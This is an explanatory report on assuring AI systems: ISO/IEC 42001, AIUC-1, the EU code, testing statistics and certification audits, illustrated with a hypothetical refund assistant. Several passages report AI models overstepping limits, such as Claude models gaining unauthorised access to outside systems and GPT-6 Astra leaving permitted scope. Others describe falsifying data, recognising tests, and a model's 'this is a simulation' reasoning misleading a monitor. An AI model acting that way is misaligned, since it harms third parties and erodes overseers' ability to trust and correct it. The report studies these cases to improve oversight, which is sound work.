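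A useful log contains the customer's messages, every tool request with its amount and result, the version of the model and the name of anyone who approved the payment. It doesn't need to include the model's written reasoning. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends recording inputs, actions and approvals instead, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. The firm should store the log where engineers can add entries but can't alter them. The log also needs deletion dates, since a record of 200,000 conversations a month is a target for thieves.

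### Retirement

No control in A.6 deals with decommissioning a system. The rest of Annex A mentions decommissioning only in a control on documenting staff and their skills, and Annex C lists it as a possible source of risk. NIST matched its own item on phasing out systems safely to the guidance on operation and monitoring, which doesn't discuss decommissioning either.

This gap matters because a retired system can still do damage. If the refund firm replaces its assistant but leaves the old access key working, anyone who finds the key can request refunds through a system that nobody monitors. The firm should cancel the old system's keys, pass open claims to employees or the new assistant, and delete stored customer data that it no longer needs. It should keep the logs for as long as customers can dispute a decision.

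### How far the standard names techniques

Event logging is therefore the only specific technique that the controls in A.6 and A.7 clearly require. The guidance in Annex B gives many more as examples, including data cleaning, scaling, labelling and the F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error. An organisation doesn't have to explain in its Statement of Applicability why it ignored these examples. Lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001* similarly describe the life-cycle controls as placing requirements on the process while leaving many details undefined.

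As a result, a firm that strictly limits its assistant's tools and a firm that relies on an instruction to the model can both conform, if both have documented their choice and accepted the residual risk.

### The boundary with ISO/IEC 27001

A thief who steals an engineer's password can download the customers' orders without attacking the AI. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the defence against such thefts to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, whose annex lists 93 safeguards, including access control, encryption, backups and secure coding. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends integrating the two management systems, but an organisation can be certified to one without the other, so a buyer concerned about data theft should ask for both certificates.

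As a rough rule, ISO/IEC 27001 supplies the measures that would protect any software, and ISO/IEC 42001 adds what an organisation must consider because the system uses AI. Some safeguards serve both. For example, one set of logs can show the security team who entered a system and the AI team what the assistant did, if the teams plan the logging together.

Other threats can go unaddressed because neither team takes responsibility for them. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 tells organisations to identify security threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker works out training data from a model's answers. It doesn't mention prompt injection. An attacker can use prompt injection through the ordinary customer chat without a password, so each team may regard it as the other's problem. The refund firm should make one named person responsible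 for it.

### AIUC-1, a scheme with named safeguards

AIUC-1 is much more specific. It applies to an identified agent rather than a management system. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its response, contains 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep customers' data apart |
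| B. Security | 10 | Filter inputs in real time; test resistance to attacks |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test before release; prevent harmful and out-of-scope answers |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe tool requests |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Approve changes; check suppliers; log the agent's activity |
| F. Society | 2 | Guard against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse |

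Under each requirement, AIUC lists "shoulds" and "mays". Requirement D003 covers unsafe tool requests, such as an unauthorised refund. A company should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each request, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log what happens. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "may". An auditor would look at the settings, the limits and the records of tool requests, and a separate test would check whether the agent can be made to act without authority.

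Some whole requirements are optional too. AIUC's response describes five as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring the agent across risk categories (C008), letting users intervene in real time (C009), quality management (E013) and transparency documents (E017). A buyer who assumes that people oversee every certified agent could therefore be wrong. By contrast, an earlier review by Resilient Cyber described all seven of the data and privacy requirements at the time as mandatory.

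AIUC-1 also requires companies to have expert third parties test the agent at least every three months for harmful and out-of-scope outputs, invented answers, unsafe tool requests and risks that the customer defines. Companies must also run tests with adversarial inputs at least quarterly. Quarterly testing suits a product that changes every few weeks better than an annual audit does. But none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so a buyer needs the test results as well as the certificate. Cursor, a certified company whose agents write software, offers its report, including the scope and detailed results, through an online portal.

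AIUC revises the text every quarter. The July 2026 release includes two requirements aimed largely at coding agents: keeping passwords and access keys out of generated code, among other places (A008), and promoting secure patterns in that code (B010). According to *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), which the coding company Lovable wrote with AIUC in May, the reason is that a chatbot produces text for someone to read, while a coding agent produces software that acts directly on a company's systems. Lovable announced its own certificate a week after the July release (Gustafsson (2026), *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*). Frequent revision keeps the scheme up to date, but two certificates from the same year may rest on different requirements, so buyers should check the version.

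### Who tests, who audits and who profits

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine a company's safeguards and documents, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's team looks for gaps, helps the company close them and tests the agent before the auditor carries out the full audit. This usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had also become an accredited assessor.

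AIUC's role in closing the gaps is a weakness because AIUC then tests an agent it has helped to prepare. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy on such systems, since they would end up judging their own advice.

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that certification lets a company buy this insurance. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the policies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

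AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a fair point for losses that AIUC insures itself. If AIUC had insured the refund firm against wrongful refunds and AIUC's testers missed a fault, AIUC would have to pay. But an older customer who gives up on a valid €80 refund never makes an insurance claim, so AIUC has much less financial reason to look for wrongful refusals. The incentive also weakens if another insurer carries most of the risk, or if many certified companies don't buy insurance.

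Zeltser also criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which lets the seller decide which agent to certify, with which tools and data. (AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board.) The seller also chooses and pays the auditor, as it would for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The standard's wording supports this for the society domain, where companies must "implement or document" guardrails.

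AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should inform a bank's judgement, never replace it, and that relying on a few assurance providers could create false confidence. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. That may bring more outside scrutiny, but conflicts of interest will remain as long as AIUC tests, certifies and insures the same agents.

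### Mitigations in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines open-ended wording with a few detailed measures. Its Commitments 5, 6 and 8 apply only to models that pose systemic risk.

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand attacks, such as attempts to talk the model out of its refusals or to retrain it. The code's examples include filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. A company can choose among these or use something else, as long as the remaining risk meets its own criteria.

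The code is more specific about security. Under Commitment 6, a company states which attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders and its own staff. An appendix lists measures to prevent theft of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These measures include a register of every place where the company stores unreleased parameters, multi-factor authentication, and encryption with at least 256-bit security. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one.

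The two commitments probably differ in detail because experts agree more about some safeguards than others. Security engineers have long experience with encryption and access control, but nobody has an equally reliable method for making a model refuse every dangerous request. Neither commitment would do much to prevent wrongful refunds, so the refund firm still needs its own safeguards.

### Six safeguards for the refund firm

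The refund firm can borrow ideas from AIUC-1 without buying the certificate. It could add these six safeguards to its Statement of Applicability:

| Safeguard | Requirement it answers | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares stored returns policies with the shops' websites every night | ISO/IEC 42001 A.7.4, data quality | Dated list of differences and corrections |
| Engineers run 3,000 old claims and a set of attacks through each new version | ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.4, verification and validation; AIUC-1 C002, testing before release | Results for each version, with the name of the person who approved it |
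| Payment software rejects refunds for other customers' orders or above the price paid | Firm's own safeguard under clause 6.1.3; AIUC-1 D003, unsafe tool requests | Log of rejected requests and the reason for each |
| Payment software limits refunds per account and pauses all payments at €15,000 an hour | Firm's own safeguard under clause 6.1.3; AIUC-1 D003, rate limits and transaction caps | Log of each time a limit stopped a payment, and who lifted it |
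| Engineers can return to the previous version within 15 minutes | ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.5, deployment, and A.6.2.6, operation | Date and duration of each drill and each real rollback |
| Software logs every message, tool request, model version and approval | ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.8, event logs; AIUC-1 E015, activity logs | The log, and a weekly check that it matches the payments made |

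## Measuring whether a safeguard works

An auditor could use these records to confirm that the six safeguards are running, but not that they reduce the number of wrongful refunds the refund firm pays. Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to measure and analyse. The organisation must also keep the results as evidence and evaluate how effective its management system is.

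### From a claim to a decision (clause 9.1)

The refund firm could follow six steps:

| Step | The refund firm's entry |
|---|---|
| State the claim | The safeguards keep losses from wrongful refunds below €50,000 a year |
| Choose a measure | Wrongful refunds per month, estimated from shops' complaints and an analyst's check of 1,000 randomly chosen payments |
| Set a threshold before testing | No more than 100 a month, or 1 in 2,000 conversations |
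| Test | Engineers run conversations with known answers through each new version |
| Monitor in use | The analyst reports the estimate every month |
| Act on the result | Above 100, the firm lowers the €100 approval limit within a week; above 200, it returns to the previous version |

The claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, which rules out "the assistant has robust fraud protection". The threshold is calculated from the claim. At an average of €40 each, €50,000 a year covers 1,250 wrongful refunds, or about 100 a month. The firm should also decide in advance how it will respond if the count is higher, because a manager who sees 130 wrongful refunds for March can easily find a reason why the month was unusual.

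It is better to count the wrongful refunds that get through and the valid claims that the assistant refuses than to count the refunds that the software blocks. The number of blocked refunds doesn't track the risk, because it rises when the software improves, but also when more people attempt fraud or when the software starts blocking honest customers.

Even a low count doesn't show that the safeguard caused it, since fraud may have fallen for other reasons. To find out, the firm needs to compare results with and without the safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made such a comparison when it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI published the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In this test, explicitly ruling out internet access, rather than not mentioning it,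 cut the share of runs in which Astra went outside the permitted scope from 12% (60 of 499) to 0.4% (2 of 500).

The refund firm could switch on a new fraud filter for half of its shops, chosen at random, and compare wrongful refunds in the two halves. It could also run the filter without blocking anything, record what it would have blocked, and have an analyst check those cases. Comparing this month with last month is easier but gives weaker evidence, because fraud probably changes with the season.

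The Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), written for companies that build the most capable models, follows a similar order. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they suffice, and plans how to reassess them after release. It must then justify why the evidence and the plan are enough. Clause 9.1 doesn't require this justification, but the refund firm would benefit from it. A safeguard that stops a single dishonest customer may do little against a group with 50 accounts, and the firm would have to explain which of the two it had tested against.

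### What TVS Supply Chain Solutions measured

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, has an AI assistant called Sidekick that answers employees' questions from company documents and program code. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company compared ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems. The company identified monitoring and measurement as one of three areas to focus on, along with AI risks and continuous improvement.

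The company's monitoring system recorded the number of prompts and users, the average response time and the number of messages per session. Staff sent more than 500 prompts in March and April 2025 and more than 250 in May and June. On some dates the average response time rose to 46 seconds. Of the 24 IT staff the company interviewed, 16 valued how well Sidekick found information, 13 wanted more technical detail, and eight raised concerns, including about job security and the disclosure of clients' information.

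TVS learned more from the interviews than from the usage figures. A fall in prompts could mean that Sidekick gave bad answers, that staff had satisfied their curiosity, or that June was quiet. None of these figures measures whether a safeguard works, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues present them only as a starting point for later measures of performance and safety, such as incident reports.

TVS could go further by having experts compare 300 answers with the source documents. It could also test whether an employee can get Sidekick to reveal a document they have no right to open. The interviewees had no major concerns as long as the access levels were right, so that safeguard is worth testing separately. However, usage figures alone could largely satisfy an auditor under clause 9.1.

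### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the refund firm's engineers run 300 randomly chosen conversations through a new version and find no wrongful refunds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

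| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrongful refunds this allows in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 11,600 |
| 300 | 1% | About 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 20 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean tests can't rule out 2,000 wrongful refunds a month. Showing that the rate is below the firm's threshold of 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean tests. Running them may cost little, but someone has to determine the right outcome of each conversation, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each.

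The firm can save much of this work by testing where failures are likely. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 contains a false claim. If the assistant rejects all 300 false claims in a test, the firm can be fairly confident that the assistant pays no more than 1% of such claims, or one in every 10,000 conversations. This conclusion holds only if the test claims resemble real ones and the estimate of 1 in 100 is about right. The test also doesn't cover mistakes on honest claims, such as paying someone twice.

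One failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The UK AI Security Institute found two failures in 500 runs, so the bound is about 1.3%, three times the observed rate.

Large samples can reveal failures that small ones would probably miss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of showing no failures. Apollo ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 100 times on this task, but that was enough because Sol falsified data in 36 runs. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, so the upper bound on its failure rate with those instructions is about 0.015%.

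A reader therefore needs to know the number of tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card didn't give the number of test items in one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks.

A reader also needs to know how many times the developer ran the full set of tests. If a system fails 1% of the time, a set of 100 tests has a 37% chance of showing no failures. A developer that runs five sets with slightly different settings has a 90% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and may be tempted to report only that one. According to Fortune, re-running evaluations under different conditions to raise scores is a known practice in the AI industry. Setting the threshold in advance doesn't prevent this unless the developer also fixes the number of attempts or reports them all.

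### False alarms when harm is rare

The refund firm is considering a filter that detects attempts to manipulate the assistant. It catches 95% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains an attempt, a million conversations contain 100 attempts, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

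In a normal month, the firm would get 19 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. If the software ended every flagged conversation, it would turn away about 2,000 honest customers to stop 19 attempts. If employees checked the alarms instead, they would need about 67 hours a month. In image searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of rare objects. If the employees missed the same share of the real attempts flagged, they and the filter together would stop about 66% of all attempts.

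The supplier could truthfully advertise the filter as 99% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. A buyer needs the catch rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how common the harm is in its own conversations. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop one more attempt a month but would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are real.

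The firm should also measure what share of its traffic goes through the filter. If the filter catches 95% of attempts but runs on only 80% of conversations, it catches 76% overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows that large companies can overlook such gaps too. Testing the accuracy of those filters would not have revealed that they were off for these chats.

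### Anthropic's search for incidents

Measuring how well a safeguard works in use also depends on finding its failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. The company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

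Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used for the search missed some transcripts that belonged in the set. According to its September account, Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

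Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic looked in the wrong set of transcripts, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. The refund firm could make the same mistake if its analyst checked only payments from the main website and forgot those from the mobile app.

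The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. With four found out of four, the formula for clean tests gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the share of such incidents that the search misses. (The shortcut 3/n doesn't work for such a small n.) Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, which made the test easier. Anthropic could get better evidence by planting a few hundred artificial incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

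The number of incidents also depends on the definition. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several other kinds of cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe and doesn't count them among the four incidents.

### Two safeguards that miss the same cases

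Firms often combine safeguards because each one misses something. Suppose the refund firm's fraud filter misses 5% of false claims and its reviewers miss 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both (5% × 10%). If the reviewers miss every claim that the filter misses, 5% get past both. The firm can't tell from the separate rates which case is closer to the truth.

Dependence is likely when two safeguards use the same information. If the filter and the reviewers both judge a claim by its photo, a good AI-generated picture of a broken vase may fool both. Checking the courier's delivery record would be more likely to catch the false claim, even if this check misses more false claims overall than the reviewers do. The firm can measure the overlap by running both safeguards on the same 1,000 false claims and counting those that get past both. It can also give the reviewers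 only the claims that the filter missed, without telling them so.

Anthropic found a clear case of dependence when it tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. In one incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, accepted this reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

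Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor isn't always better. In another incident, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. It would make sense to run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it, and to measure how often both miss the same case.

Anthropic's separate cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much, presumably including the work the tests are meant to involve.

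### Why the bounds mislead for AI systems

The formula for clean tests assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, which is often untrue for AI. The refund firm's old claims may all be in English, or predate the Christmas rush. Testing 3,000 versions of one claim about a broken vase would not give 3,000 independent tests. If engineers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes the same 3,000 claims, a clean result partly shows that they have fitted it to those claims. Staff should keep a separate set of claims that the engineers never see and replace some of it regularly.

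Tests omit some situations because nobody thought of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not predict misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. It had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Running the existing tests more times would have lowered the upper bound but would not have made this failure any easier to find.

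People also adapt to a safeguard. A weakness that affects 1 ordinary claim in 10,000 will probably not appear in 3,000 random tests. But if a fraudster finds it and posts it on a forum, people may use it in hundreds of claims the following week. A more informative measure for deliberate misuse is how long skilled testers take to get past the safeguard, and whether the same method then works again. These results go out of date quickly, so the firm should repeat the tests.

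The firm's results also no longer apply once the supplier changes the model, even if the supplier publishes its own tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which accompanied an October update, covers tests of prompt injection, invented answers and obedience to restrictions, but not of how the updated model handles a particular shop's returns policy.

Monitoring can reveal the effects of an unannounced change, but the firm has to distinguish them from chance variation. Suppose the analyst finds three wrongful refunds on average among the 1,000 payments checked each month. Finding five means little, because chance alone produces five or more in about one month in five. Nine or more would happen by chance only about once in 20 years, so the firm should assume something has changed. The analyst could still miss a smaller deterioration for months.

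### Models that recognise tests

Testers can count how often a model remarks that it is being tested. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests. A year later, according to OpenAI, Apollo Research found such comments in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest setting. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of recognising tests.

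If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result overstates its safety. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and testing lasted only three days. Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because even 20,000 clean runs can't show how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real.

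Falling rates of test recognition are hard to interpret too. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol commented on being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may only be less visible. Rates from different assessments also aren't comparable, and in the assessment of Astra, Apollo measured 28% for GPT-5.5.

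Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic built a simulation based on its incidents and ran each model in it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so these models might behave better in a real situation. However, Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated during the real incident, so a model's belief that its situation is fake offers little protection.

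The refund firm can reduce the problem by building its tests from real conversations, with ordinary names and order numbers, and by comparing test results with the analyst's monthly sample. If the assistant pays 0.1% of false claims in tests and 2% in use, the firm should distrust the tests. It can also rely more on safeguards outside the model. The payment software's limit of €15,000 an hour works the same way whether or not the model detects a test, so a test of that limit is much stronger evidence than a test of the model's behaviour.

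### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a particular system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, along with the assumptions that connect them. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require one, but an assurance case can bring together results that would otherwise sit in separate reports. For the claim that losses from wrongful refunds will stay below €50,000 a year, the refund firm's case might include:

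| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely proposes a wrongful refund | One failure in 3,000 test claims | The test claims include no AI-generated photos |
| The payment software prevents a sudden large loss | Engineers tried to exceed each limit, and the software stopped every attempt | The assistant can also pay customers in vouchers |
| Employees catch most false claims above €100 | Reviewers stopped 35 of 50 planted claims | The planted claims are easier to spot than real ones |
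| The firm would notice a rise in wrongful refunds | An analyst checks 1,000 payments a month | The same fake photos fool the analyst |

The last column is the most useful because it gives the firm, or an outside reviewer, a list of things to check next. It is also the easiest to neglect, since the people who write the case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway.

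The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, applies similar reasoning to AI. It is a detailed questionnaire about a single system, covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors gather technical data and documents, then use them to argue that the system meets each criterion.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to emotion-recognition software in an art installation, an interactive film whose story changes with the viewer's facial expression. They assessed only the fairness and reliability of a system they had rebuilt and improved themselves.

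The original model chose the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time, which had looked acceptable. Tests then showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups. Autischer and colleagues added data and labels and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the new model met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

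The evidence that the new model is more accurate is stronger than the evidence that its confidence is reliable. A model that is right 68% of the time should be about 68% confident on average, so the new model appears overconfident by about ten percentage points, whereas the original was too cautious. An outside reviewer might have questioned this or asked why 60% was enough.

Accuracy also varied between groups. It was 70% for women and 66% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was about 8 points, which Autischer and colleagues considered acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. They left this unresolved because they couldn't find more training data and older people aren't the installation's main audience, but they note that other uses would require a solution first. A wrong guess in the installation changes the plot of a film, but the same test results would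 be a reason to reject the software for a care home, where staff might use it to notice distress.

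## How a certification audit is carried out and where it falls short

Companies usually run such measurements and write assurance cases themselves. In a certification audit, outsiders examine the company's management system, but they have only a few days. Suppose the refund firm applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its refund assistant.

The certifier has to follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of every kind of management system, and its full text is in Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), an identical national edition. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) states that accredited work on ISO/IEC 42001 now requires compliance with it. ISO's free preview of ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers the auditors' competence and impartiality, the wording of certificates and access to confidential documents. The detailed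 rules on audit time and on conducting the audit are in the paid text. A European edition may follow, since CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment until 10 October.

### Application and audit time

In its application, the firm describes the scope it wants, its staff and technical resources, and the processes it outsources, such as running the language model. It must also name any consultant who helped build the management system. If that consultant has ties to the certifier, the usual remedy under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying the firm.

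The certifier then works out how long the audit should take. The January 2025 final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases this time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for other factors. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* recommends converting part-time AI work into full-time equivalents. If 12 engineers work only on the assistant and eight support employees each spend a quarter of their time approving refunds, the firm has 14 full-time equivalents. It could save money by leaving out the eight support employees, but the auditors might then not plan to speak to any of them. Sensiba lists omitting support teams and underestimating suppliers among the common mistakes.

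Suppose the certifier settles on seven auditor days, two for stage 1 and five for stage 2.

### Who the auditors are

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand risk assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning, and know all the Annex A controls.

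These are reasonable minimums, but a year of AI-related work could be a year managing a chatbot project, which wouldn't necessarily prepare an auditor to judge whether 3,000 test claims are enough. The lead auditor normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three audits under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead, presumably because few people had audited AI management before. The refund firm could therefore get a lead auditor who is new to AI audits.

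ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work. The client still pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges as a potential threat to impartiality.

Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. SADCAS, the accreditation service for southern Africa, uses a 92-page checklist, *Checklist ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2024). Its assessors check, for example, whether the certifier watches its auditors at work from time to time, and whether it has hinted that using a particular consultant would make certification easier.

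### Stage 1: reading the documents

In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the Statement of Applicability. They also check that the firm is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a large certifier, describes a preparatory visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review of the business with top management. Auditors at NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, also look at the initial design of the Annex A controls. According to LRQA's *Assessment process*, auditors also use stage 1 to plan the sampling for stage 2.

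At the refund firm, the auditors might notice that the monthly checks of refused claims won't start until March, so the firm has no results yet for one of its three serious risks. They would report this as an area of concern, and the certifier could postpone stage 2 until the firm has results.

Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the firm will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its safeguards work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the management system adequately without it, the audit can't go ahead. The refund firm can show the auditors its payment software, but not its supplier's language model. The certifier would probably accept this, since it is auditing how the firm manages the model.

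### Stage 2: interviews, observation and records

In stage 2, the auditors examine whether the firm has put its management system into practice and how effective the system is. They interview staff, watch them work and review records, partly on site and partly remotely if that suits the firm.

The firm agrees the dates in advance, receives the audit plan and normally provides a guide for each auditor. The refund reviewers therefore know when an auditor will be watching, and may spend two minutes on each claim that morning instead of four seconds. Last month's log is better evidence, because the reviewers can no longer change how long they spent on those claims.

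Auditors also have little time. *CEDAR-42001* breaks the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions. Five eight-hour days would allow about 15 minutes for each question and leave no time for meetings or the Annex A controls. Auditors can answer several questions with one record and settle some in stage 1, but they can't examine every safeguard in depth.

For the rule that an employee must approve refunds above €100, a typical audit might go like this:

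| Question | What the auditors do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard exist? | Read the rule, look at the software setting and request a €101 refund from a test account | Whether the rule is in place on the day of the audit |
| Do people use it? | Interview two reviewers, watch them work and check 25 records | Whether staff usually follow the rule, though they could miss occasional failures |
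| Does it work? | Read the firm's figures on wrongful refunds and the minutes of management reviews | Whether the firm evaluates the rule, but not whether its figures are right |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the auditors to assess how effectively the management system meets the firm's own objectives, and to include a statement on this in their report. Suppose the firm's limit is 100 wrongful refunds a month. If its analyst has reported 180 a month for four months and managers haven't responded, the auditors have an obvious finding. If the analyst reports only 60 because fake photos fool the analyst too, the auditors will probably accept the figure, since they don't have to submit false claims as a test or count wrongful refunds themselves.

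### A weak and a strong audit trail

An audit trail is the sequence of evidence an auditor follows from a requirement to a conclusion. In a weak trail for the approval rule, the auditor asks the head of product how approvals work and reads the procedure. The head of product opens the approval log and picks 25 entries from the previous week. Each entry has an approver's name, so the auditor writes "25 records sampled, no exceptions" and moves on after 20 minutes.

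This check couldn't have found a refund that bypassed approval, because such a refund wouldn't be in the approval log. The person with the most to lose from a bad result also chose the sample, and the auditor didn't look at whether any of the 25 approvals were right.

A strong audit trail starts with the payments. The finance department supplies a list of every refund from the past 12 months, and the auditor checks that the total matches the accounts. The auditor searches the list for any refund above €100 without an approver, then draws 25 approved refunds at random, opens each one as the reviewer saw it, and notes how long the reviewer spent on it.

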